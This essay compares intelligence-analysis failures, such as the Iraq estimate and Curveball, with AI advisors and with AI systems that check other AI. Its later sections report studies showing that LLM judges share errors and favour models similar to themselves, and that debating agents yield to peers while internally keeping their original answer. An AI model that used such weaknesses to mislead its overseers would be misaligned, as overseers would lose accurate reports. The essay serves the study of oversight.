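# What intelligence failures teach about AI advisors and the people who oversee AI

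## Intelligence advice, its post-mortems and the comparison with AI

Intelligence analysts judge what foreign governments and armed groups are doing and are likely to do next, using evidence that is incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading. Presidents, ministers, military commanders and legislators have to act on these judgments and can seldom check them. When a judgment proves badly wrong, governments and scholars often investigate why. Several decades of these investigations, called post-mortems, have left a detailed record of how expert advice fails.

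AI systems now give advice too. An AI advisor is a system whose summaries, assessments or recommendations people use to make decisions. Some of those people are overseers, who work in a company, a regulator or a government and have the duty and the power to approve, correct or stop an AI system. An overseer who relies on AI-written analysis to learn what an AI system has done, or whether it is safe, is in roughly the same position as a president reading an intelligence report. The extent of the similarity matters because intelligence services have already learned a good deal from their failures about what goes wrong and which remedies help less than expected.

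### Analysts, readers and estimates

In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes decision-makers as delegating both observation and interpretation to an intelligence service. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person. So the service recruits informants, photographs launch sites and intercepts messages, and then interprets what it has gathered.

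An analyst's job is to interpret the facts. Jack Davis, who practiced, managed and taught analysis at the CIA over half a century, described this role in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. Borrowing a remark from the former CIA director Michael Hayden, Davis observed that nobody needs an analyst when the facts settle a question. Readers therefore rely on analysts most when they have the fewest facts to check the analysts' judgments against.

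Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, sorted 3,881 judgments from the reports of one Canadian government unit. About 60% were plain forecasts, 15% were conditional forecasts (if one thing happens, another is likely to follow), and 25% were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event.

The most authoritative product of this kind in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE. The National Intelligence Council, which produces NIEs for senior policymakers, dates the first to the autumn of 1950. The council consults all the intelligence agencies before it issues an NIE, so the estimate carries the weight of a joint view. An NIE forecasts the likely course of events. It covers only foreign developments and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains, does not compare American forces and plans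 with foreign ones. Most readers see only the summary, called the "key judgments", because few have time for more. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, recalled that even a junior post on the National Security Council staff left no time to read every analysis relevant to the job.

The most notorious NIE is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, whose main judgments Senate investigators later found overstated or unsupported. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes a year of work and is a good example of how a post-mortem proceeds. In June 2003 the agencies handed over about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reporting. Committee staff read them to see how analysts had reached each conclusion, marked the conclusions that the evidence did not seem to support, and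 asked for any further evidence for them. In October they asked for any intelligence that contradicted the agencies' case. By the end they had read more than 30,000 pages and interviewed more than 200 people. The White House refused to release the relevant daily briefs to the president, so the committee could not fully establish what had reached policymakers.

The committee asked whether the judgments were reasonable given the evidence, and whether anyone had pressed analysts to shape them. It left the comparison with what searchers found in Iraq after the war to a later phase. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) explains why that comparison should be kept separate. Jervis, a political scientist who wrote a study for the CIA in 1979 on its slowness to see that the Shah of Iran might fall, distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence failure". Anyone can spot the first, a mismatch between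 the estimate and what later information reveals. The second is a failure to deliver what good intelligence work could have, and identifying it requires judging what evidence the service could have collected and how well analysts used the evidence they had.

### AI advice already in use

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, in Government Executive, also describes his plans to put "AI coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms. They will help draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the standards of tradecraft, the working methods of analysts. Ellis said these tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. But within a decade, the agency plans to have officers manage teams of AI agents and to treat AI as an "autonomous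 mission partner". The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the report was written with no human involvement, and reports that every analytic platform would have AI coworkers within two years. Ellis's remarks, as Government Executive reported them, establish only that AI generated the report. They leave open who chose the question, selected the sources or read the draft before it went out, and how far an error could have spread depends on those details.

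The agency's direction did not change over the following months. In a speech on June 30, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*) spoke of "widespread adoption of AI" and said that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct its course as it went, since no approach was free of risk. He added that only people can decide which path to follow. That is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because people also made the decisions in 2003. A person can have full authority over a decision and still get nearly everything they know about it from an advisor.

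Writers in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, disagree about where the danger lies. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst, warns that agencies risk becoming obsolete if they don't remake their methods around AI tools. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Both warnings could be right. An officer who runs a team of AI agents is also their overseer, who has to approve or correct their work and learns about it largely from what the agents write.

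### The comparison as an argument

The case for learning from intelligence failures has four premises.

1. People who oversee AI depend on analysis that they cannot fully check.
2. Readers of intelligence are in the same position.
3. When intelligence misled its readers, the failures had causes that investigators could identify.
4. AI advice shares some of those causes.

If all four hold, AI advice can mislead overseers in familiar ways, and remedies aimed at those causes are worth trying. The argument shows only that this can happen, not how often, and it does not cover faults peculiar to AI.

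Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that overseers depend on what they cannot check requires evidence of how organizations use AI: who reads what, how much raw material lies behind it, and how long the reader has. Historical cases cannot provide this. The CIA's statements are evidence of this kind for only one agency, and much of what they describe is still planned.

Accounts such as Martin's make the dependence of intelligence readers easier to document, but those readers were never helpless. Betts notes that leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Jervis adds that the known weaknesses of intelligence give policymakers license to follow their own intuitions when they dislike an estimate. A president has met foreign leaders, reads the newspapers and has political instincts about what a rival will do. An overseer may have no comparable feel for what an AI system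 will do, and in that respect is worse off. But an overseer can test an AI advisor in a way that nobody could test the analysts who wrote the Iraq estimate, by asking it the same question fifty times with one piece of evidence removed or reversed and seeing whether the answer changes.

The claim that intelligence failures have identifiable causes rests mainly on post-mortems and partly on experiments on human judgment. Establishing that AI shares those causes requires tests of AI systems, and historical cases can only suggest what to test for. It is also easy to mistake a shared symptom for a shared cause. An analyst might overstate a conclusion because a manager dislikes hedging, while a language model might overstate the same conclusion because its training rewarded confident answers. The two texts would look alike, but a rule protecting analysts from their managers would not fix the model's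 overstatement.

Of the four premises, the one about causes determines how useful the comparison is in practice. If investigators misidentified what went wrong in 1978 or 2002, looking for the same faults in AI would mean looking for the wrong things.

### How far to trust a post-mortem

Investigators already know the outcome, which Davis says leads to hindsight bias, in which critics overrate how well they would have done themselves and underrate the difficulty of working through ambiguous information. The Senate committee's staff, many of them former analysts, tried to avoid this bias by setting aside the post-war discoveries until they had finished with the pre-war material. But the committee claimed to have done so only "to the greatest extent possible", and trying to ignore an answer is a weak substitute for not knowing it. The investigators also had more time. The CIA's John McLaughlin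 complained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, that the senators had spent a year dissecting a document that the agencies had had less than a month to produce.

The committee also acknowledged that an analyst can do "meticulous and skillful analysis and be completely wrong", and that a careless analyst can be completely right. Jervis generalizes this point, arguing that people like to think bad results come from bad procedures, so they infer from a wrong answer that the thinking must have been flawed. He found significant errors in the work on both Iran and Iraq, but the analysts' inferences were not unreasonable, and at several points they fitted the available information better than the conclusions that turned out to be correct. Jervis argues that better work would have made the judgments less certain but would not have changed them.

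If the best reading of the evidence can be false, no procedure guarantees a true answer, and the advisor's duty is to convey how much room for error remains. Davis's practical way to sort the cases is to ask whether an available method would have produced a sound judgment. Analysts are to blame if they regularly used such a method but neglected it in that case. Managers are to blame if other priorities crowded the method out, and leaders are if politics did. If no available method would have worked, Davis blames history.

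Betts argued in 1978 that failures of this kind are inevitable, because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow a disaster weaken over time. He also argued that many sources of error are dilemmas, in which fixing one fault worsens another. Israel's experience in 1973, which Betts discusses in the article's notes, is an example. The Israeli command rated an Arab attack more likely in May of that year than in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and he could no longer sway his colleagues in October, when he was right. Successful warnings are also hard to identify, because an attacker who learns that surprise is lost may call off the attack, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

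Betts attributes the major failures less to analysts missing the relevant data than to the psychology of the leaders who receive it. The usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis, appointed devil's advocates and rival teams of advocates, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. Betts adds in a note to the article that a person without expertise has trouble arbitrating between experts who disagree. This is closely relevant to any plan to give an overseer several AI advisors that argue with each other.

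*Curing Analytic Pathologies* (Cooper, 2005) is more hopeful. Cooper, who served on the staff of the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, traces the serious failures to analysts' ingrained habits, which better practice could change. He and Betts disagree less than they appear to, because Betts denies that reform can abolish failure, and a method that halved the frequency of failures would be consistent with that claim. A weakness of Cooper's diagnosis is the lack of an adequate body of case studies covering successes as well as failures, which Fritz Ermarth, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, conceded in the study's foreword.

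Jervis calls looking only at failures "searching on the dependent variable", and holds that it makes a proper test of causes impossible. Suppose that eight out of ten failed estimates rested on an assumption that nobody had written down. If 72 out of 90 successful estimates did too, the rate is 80% in both groups, which gives no reason to blame unwritten assumptions for the failures. Comparing episodes within a single case can still show that a proposed cause is plausible.

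The numbers in that example are invented, but Davis describes a real fault that fits it. Post-mortems commonly blame failures on "mind-set", an expert's settled mental model of how a country or an issue works. Davis agrees that mind-set misleads, but he also observes that it produces satisfactory judgments most of the time, because events mostly continue as they were going. He adds that agencies deliberately build it up through long study and postings abroad. Since mind-set is present in nearly every estimate, good or bad, it cannot by itself explain the bad ones.

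Inquiries also examine some failures and not others. Davis notes that the public usually makes little of a failure to foresee good news. On November 9, 1989, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why the Berlin Wall was unlikely to come down soon when an aide came in and urged him to turn on the television. Inquiries can even be selective within a single case. The Brookings commentary *Can the C.I.A. Really Be That Bad?* called the Senate's verdict seriously unfair, partly because the agencies had correctly answered one of the three main questions about Iraq, whether it had meaningful operational links to al-Qaeda.

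### A score for ordinary forecasts

Mandel and Barnes scored the routine work along with the mistakes, which post-mortems cannot do. They studied the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the Canadian government's strategic analysis unit, from March 2005 to December 2011. In the internal versions of reports, the division's 15 analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities on a nine-step scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

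Two experts from outside the division then determined what had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded. Of 2,315 plain forecasts, 1,943 had numbers, and 1,562 of those had a clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes removed 48 of these because teams had made them or data were missing, which left 1,514.

In 94% of these the analyst had been on the right side of even odds. The main measure was the Brier score. For each forecast one takes the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared differences (*f* − *o*)² over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. The score also splits into parts:

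Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score that someone would earn by always stating the overall frequency of events. Discrimination, which measures how well the analysts told events that would happen from those that would not, removed 76% of that uncertainty. For the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, the figure was about 20%. Miscalibration, the mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, was small. Unexpectedly, the analysts were underconfident. The correction that fit the data raised a stated 75% to 90% and lowered a stated 25% to 10%. It cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Underconfidence was greater on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

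The exclusions account for little of the result. When Mandel and Barnes put the ambiguous outcomes back in, the score worsened only to 0.090. When they instead added the forecasts without numbers, treating each as a coin toss, it was 0.097. A more serious reservation is that the analysts chose what to forecast as they wrote their reports and could skip what they felt unable to call, whereas Tetlock's experts answered questions that a researcher had set. The forecasts also came from a single Canadian division, and managers and colleagues had reviewed them before anyone counted them.

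A forecaster can also be accurate on average and still make disastrous errors. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted, "I was only wrong twice." Mandel and Barnes weighted every forecast equally, but an overseer may care most about errors like those two. Their result still counts against reading the post-mortems as showing that analysts are habitually bad at their work. The famous failures look more like rare errors by people whose methods usually worked, which makes the causes harder to isolate.

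Choosing a remedy is also difficult, because correcting a bias requires first knowing its direction and size. McLaughlin expected the criticism over Iraq to make the CIA avoid firm conclusions and fill its summaries with caveats. Mandel and Tetlock worry about this reaction in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. Training warns analysts against overconfidence but almost ignores underconfidence, so it may make an overly cautious service even more cautious and its reports less useful. Most intelligence organizations don't know the direction or size of their bias because they don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. Tracking an AI advisor's accuracy should be far easier, since it can answer thousands of questions with little effort. The questions would have to concern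 events later than anything in its training data, or hindsight would distort the test as it does post-mortems.

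## Groupthink and agreement that is not independent

Someone who cannot check an advisor's work can at least ask another advisor. Readers of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq seemed to have many advisors already, because such an estimate gives the joint view of all the American intelligence agencies. The Senate committee that investigated the estimate blamed "group think" for the agencies' shared mistake. But groupthink is only one reason advisors agree on a wrong answer, and the usual remedies for it do little about the others.

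### What groupthink is

The psychologist Irving Janis gave "groupthink" its technical meaning in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of American foreign policy disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He used the word for how people think when they belong to a close-knit group and their wish for unanimity overrides their effort to weigh the alternatives realistically. Members go along with a plan they would have doubted on their own. They keep their doubts to themselves, take one another's silence for agreement and put pressure on anybody who objects. Some become what Janis called "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the group.

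Advisors can also agree on something false without influencing one another. Analysts who have never met may hold the same assumption because they learned the same history. They may rely on the same informant, or on several reports that all come from one. Advisors have correlated errors, whatever the cause, when they are wrong on the same questions more often than chance would predict from their individual error rates.

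One way to separate groupthink from other causes of agreement is to give each advisor the same papers in a separate room and collect written answers before anyone talks. This should remove agreement that came from a wish to fit in, but agreement that came from a shared assumption or source will survive. It will also look more convincing than before, because the reader knows that the advisors did not confer.

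### The making of the Iraq estimate

Senators asked for the estimate between September 9 and 17, 2002, as Congress debated war. The responsible officer at the National Intelligence Council had been told to begin by the morning of September 12. Four officers divided the work and, short of time, started from language in the agencies' existing papers. The council sent out a draft on September 23, held an all-day meeting with the agencies' analysts on September 25, and sent out a second draft the next day. The agencies' senior representatives approved the estimate on October 1, and it went to print the same day. A National Intelligence Estimate typically took three to six months, and the council's vice chairman told Senate investigators that even 60 days would have been very fast.

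To save time, the council did not submit the draft to peer review or a panel of outside experts. The vice chairman said that involving four officers had amounted to a "virtual peer review", and that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus" because nobody had different views. He may have been right about their views, but a reviewer who shared the conclusion could still have checked whether the evidence supported the wording. The Senate committee later found that the evidence did not support the wording of most of the main judgments.

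Haste appears to have had little effect on the basic judgments. An analyst at the Department of Energy complained that the usual months of meetings, with "a little bit of blood on the floor", had not taken place. But most of the analysts the investigators interviewed thought more time would have improved only the wording, and the committee agreed. The analysts had already reached their conclusion before the meeting.

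In its third conclusion, the committee diagnosed groupthink. Analysts, collectors and managers shared a presumption that Iraq had active and growing weapons programs, and the committee listed four signs of groupthink in their work: they examined few alternatives, gathered information selectively, felt pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and rationalized collectively. Most of its examples show people seeing what they expected to see. Those who recruited informants were instructed to find out where the weapons were, on the assumption that they existed. Analysts and collectors assumed that informants who denied the programs were lying or ignorant. When United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no sign of germ-weapon work at an institute named in the estimate, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience. They also took Iraq's use of front companies as a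 sign of guilt, although Iraq used such companies to import legitimate goods.

An analyst working alone with the same expectation could have made every one of these mistakes. The committee traced the expectation to events all the analysts knew about. Iraq had hidden its programs before 1991, its nuclear progress had then surprised the agencies, and they had lost their best information when the inspectors left in 1998. Only one sign on the committee's list, pressure to conform, distinguishes groupthink from a shared assumption. The committee's explanation of the finding gives no example of an analyst who gave way to colleagues.

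The presidential commission's account of the same failure involves no social pressure. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics had faulted the agencies for not sharing what they knew. On Iraq, according to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), analysts knew well enough what their colleagues thought, and the problem was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing". Jervis also rejects the groupthink label because Janis's theory concerns small groups whose members deal with one another face to face. The estimate also included several agencies' dissents, which a group bent on unanimity would have tried to prevent.

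Other critics point to the influence of policymakers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift from earlier assessments to the October estimate suggests, without proving, that policy influenced the analysts. The historian John Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to the public "White Paper" that supposedly summarized the estimate. A draft of it existed in July 2002, two months before anyone began to write the estimate. Neither argument rules out a shared assumption, and the Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the errors. But pressure from above could also move many analysts in the same direction at once, even if none of them cared what the others thought.

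Shared assumptions among the analysts best explain the failure, though the record doesn't rule out some conformity. If this explanation is right, the failure was also harder to prevent, because separating the analysts or encouraging them to speak up would have changed little.

### One informant, almost a hundred reports

The estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because the agencies believed that Iraq was making germ agents in mobile laboratories. Nearly all the evidence for the laboratories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, refused the Americans direct access, and passed his statements to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the WMD Commission, that branch sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.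 It did not try to establish whether he was truthful. Its officials regarded the branch as a "conduit" and left his credibility to the analysts, who judged his story by its detail and technical plausibility, both of which a well-informed liar can supply.

Three other informants appeared to back up Curveball, with one report each. One was an asylum seeker, who took back his statement in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Department's collectors issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but they forgot to recall his report. Analysts began using it again in July, and it went into the estimate. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources", which hid how much the claim depended on Curveball. The CIA withdrew his reporting as fabricated only in May 2004, more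 than a year after the invasion.

Officials could mistake repetition for corroboration in several ways. Analysts could not tell from most CIA human-source reports whether a series came from one informant or several. A CIA division chief who heard in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other evidence existed and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". Allied services had judged the core of the reporting reliable at a meeting in 2001, but they were judging the same man's story. Chemical-weapons analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little in the way of chemical weapons, but the germ-weapon reports reversed that shift, an instance of layering. After the invasion, officials showed Curveball photographs of two captured trailers, and he identified parts like those he had described. Investigators later judged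 that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

People did object to Curveball. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer argued that nobody had properly vetted him and that the agency should not rely on him, but a weapons analyst argued the opposite and prevailed. When CIA staff raised the vetting again in February 2003, an official on the Defense Department side complained by email that the CIA was "up to their old tricks". These offices were rivals, unlike the close-knit groups that Janis studied.

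A simplified calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose a reader starts by thinking that there is a 20% chance that the laboratories exist, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an informant is four times as likely to report them if they exist as if they do not. This figure is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new report:

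Three independent reports: 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%

One report received three times: 1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, or even odds, a probability of 50%

The copies have a likelihood ratio of 1 because, once the first report exists, they will arrive whether or not the laboratories exist. In practice, repetition can provide slightly more evidence, since a liar who talks for long enough may contradict himself or the facts. Curveball's account conflicted with satellite images from 2001, which showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. Analysts set the images aside and suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure put there to deceive them.

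*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes language models that make the same mistake when they judge claims from news stories, counting copies of one story as confirmation. The copies are hard to filter out because software that compares the meaning of texts rated independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original story as rewrites of it. A filter based on similarity could therefore discard real corroboration along with the copies.

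The copies need not look alike. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models distinct medical publications, some of which came from the same clinical trial, and the models gave those that shared a trial too much credit as separate evidence. As the title indicates, recognizing that two papers shared a trial did not ensure that a model took this into account when weighing them. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which compares models' conclusions with exact Bayesian answers, reports that simply telling a model to watch for shared sources can make it give less weight to evidence that is not a copy.

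### One assumption, one estimator

Israel failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria on October 6, 1973, mainly because its military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis called this assumption the "Concept". It had once been a fairly accurate account of Egyptian thinking, but in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the aircraft. Israeli analysts still relied on the Concept in the autumn of 1973, when they explained the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise.

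Military intelligence had a near-monopoly on national estimates. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, collected information but had no comparable research staff, and the foreign ministry's research staff was weak, so a minister who wanted a second opinion would have struggled to find one. In the first days of October, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in the Southern Command, wrote that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the warning up. The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, blamed a stubborn attachment to the Concept and recommended stronger research bodies outside military intelligence.

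This was sensible, but the American experience in 2002 suggests a limit. The United States had about 15 intelligence agencies, and most of them reached the same wrong conclusion about Iraq. Adding estimators helps if the new ones collect different evidence or start from different assumptions, but estimators who adopt the Concept and work from the same files will repeat the error.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

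A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys gives a rough count of the independent opinions in a group. It can be applied to *n* advisors who are about equally reliable, where *r* is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. An *r* of 0 means that one advisor's error on a question gives no clue to whether another was wrong, and an *r* of 1 means that they are always wrong together.

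Averaging *n* independent judgments divides the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by *n*. When errors correlate, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent advisors who would do as well:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of *r* = 0.5, 16 advisors are equivalent to 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9, independent advisors. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 would raise the effective number for the same 16 advisors to 6.4.

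The formula describes the reliability of an average and does not directly predict how often a majority vote will be right, but voting has a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when every pair of models has the same error correlation, the chance of a wrong verdict can level off above zero no matter how many models are added. The formula also misses any bias that shifts all the advisors' answers by the same amount, because correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together.

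Calculating *r* takes many questions with known answers, so one estimate is not enough to calculate it for the analysts of 2002, but it is easy to calculate for AI models.

### Shared errors in AI models

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Random choice would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed.

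The random baseline somewhat exaggerates the excess, because some wrong options are more tempting than others for both people and machines. But an overseer most wants a second opinion when the wrong answer is tempting.

The consequences for AI that checks other AI are the subject of Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity starts from how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, and removes what their accuracy alone would produce:

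similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Nine models then graded, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Part of this reflected better answers, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model from Meta, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability. Goel and colleagues note that these are correlations, and that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

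Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs, each already labeled by 100 people. The models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by Kish's formula made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%), while independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

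Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the standard was a majority of human labelers, but ambiguity is not the main explanation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the labelers agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7 independent models, and on a different task with fixed answers they counted as 2.0. Using models from different companies did not help much either. The two most correlated models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

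Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors are more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models judge which of two responses was better and compared different panels of judges on the same 400 pairs. The open models below are five small ones that anyone can download. The ten-judge panel uses each of them twice, with a different prompt each time.

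| Panel | Average member right | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three of the best models from three companies count as 1.4 independent judges, and they make the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Yet their majority beats that of the much more independent panel of ten by more than 30 points. The ten often tie, and a tie counts as wrong. Independence alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a panel's majority is right. The panel of ten and the mixed panel in the last row both count as about 3.8 independent judges, but the mixed panel's majority is right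 far more often.

The figure for the three strong models may be too high. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on some items, accurate models will all be marked wrong on them, and the fewer real errors the models make, the larger the share of their recorded errors that comes from those items. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the answers at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But they tested this on the ten weaker judges, which make far more errors of their own. How much of the correlation among frontier models comes from bad answer keys is still unknown.

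The same pattern appears in different tasks. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that, on three tests of questions about images, 17 models from eight families are equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates repeatedly. The random variation between a model's attempts was nearly independent, so averaging the attempts removed it. But the models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging across all 15 models did not reduce the bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four.

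Nobody has established why models make the same errors. Shared training data is the most obvious possible cause. Hossain and colleagues tested another, training on human preferences, and found that it slightly lowered the correlation among small models. The questions themselves may be part of the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 items that a cheaper, different kind of model had confidently got wrong. The language models made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. Possibly the written criterion clearly supported one answer and the official label was different. If so, the remedy is to write a better criterion, and adding a fourth judge would not help.

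There is weak evidence that models are growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that a measure of agreement rose from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. The newer models in that sample were also larger and more often closed, so the effect of age is hard to isolate. The newest models are also clearly not copies of each other. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used models from different providers to measure properties of texts, and on one measure the scores of two frontier models correlated at only 0.61. Two models can still share a blind spot even if their scores differ.

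### When models see one another's answers

Each model in the panels above answered without seeing the others' answers, as in the procedure with separate rooms, so groupthink cannot explain those results. Groupthink can occur when AI agents work in teams or debate, exchanging answers over several rounds until they settle on one.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) comes closest to what Janis described. Each model first completed a statement that depended on an unstated intermediate fact. It then faced peers who unanimously gave a different answer, and some models gave in. The researchers then looked for the original intermediate fact in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. In a control that hid or removed the model's earlier answer, the fact was still there in all four models tested. Hiding the earlier answer also changed how often models gave in. For one small Qwen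 model, the rate rose from 8% to 89%.

An agent can join a consensus while its internal state still reflects the view it gave up, in which case a count of votes will overstate the agreement. The agent then resembles a committee member who keeps quiet. But this does not show that the agent wants to belong, the motive in Janis's theory, so a fix aimed at that motive might do nothing.

Conformity also depends on who the peers are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed more to wrong answers from a majority of their own group than to wrong answers from outsiders. Conformity is not always harmful. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that following a majority improved a group's results when the majority was better and damaged them when it was worse, and that a single such step sometimes decided the outcome.

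An overseer usually cannot tell which kind of majority they are seeing, so it is safer to collect the models' answers before the models confer. Doing so may lose little accuracy. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answers when both sets of answers were combined in the same way.

### Asking several models

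A panel can still be useful. Kohli's nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, so the vote was better than a model picked at random. It did not beat the best model, but an overseer can identify the best model only by testing all of them on questions with known answers. Where such a test exists, the best model may be the better choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 84.3% for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best one. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority vote still got some of these wrong because, on average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

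Disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement as a signal that a person should check the answer. In Kohli's data, the nine models split on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was right on 63.1% of those, compared with 90.9% of the unanimous ones. A person who reviewed every split would have examined 68% of the items and had the chance to catch about 250 of the majority's 280 errors, or 90%. Reviewing the same number of items at random would have covered 68% of the errors. Disagreement is therefore a real signal, but using it would have meant reviewing most of the items, and it would have missed the 29 errors on which all nine models agreed.

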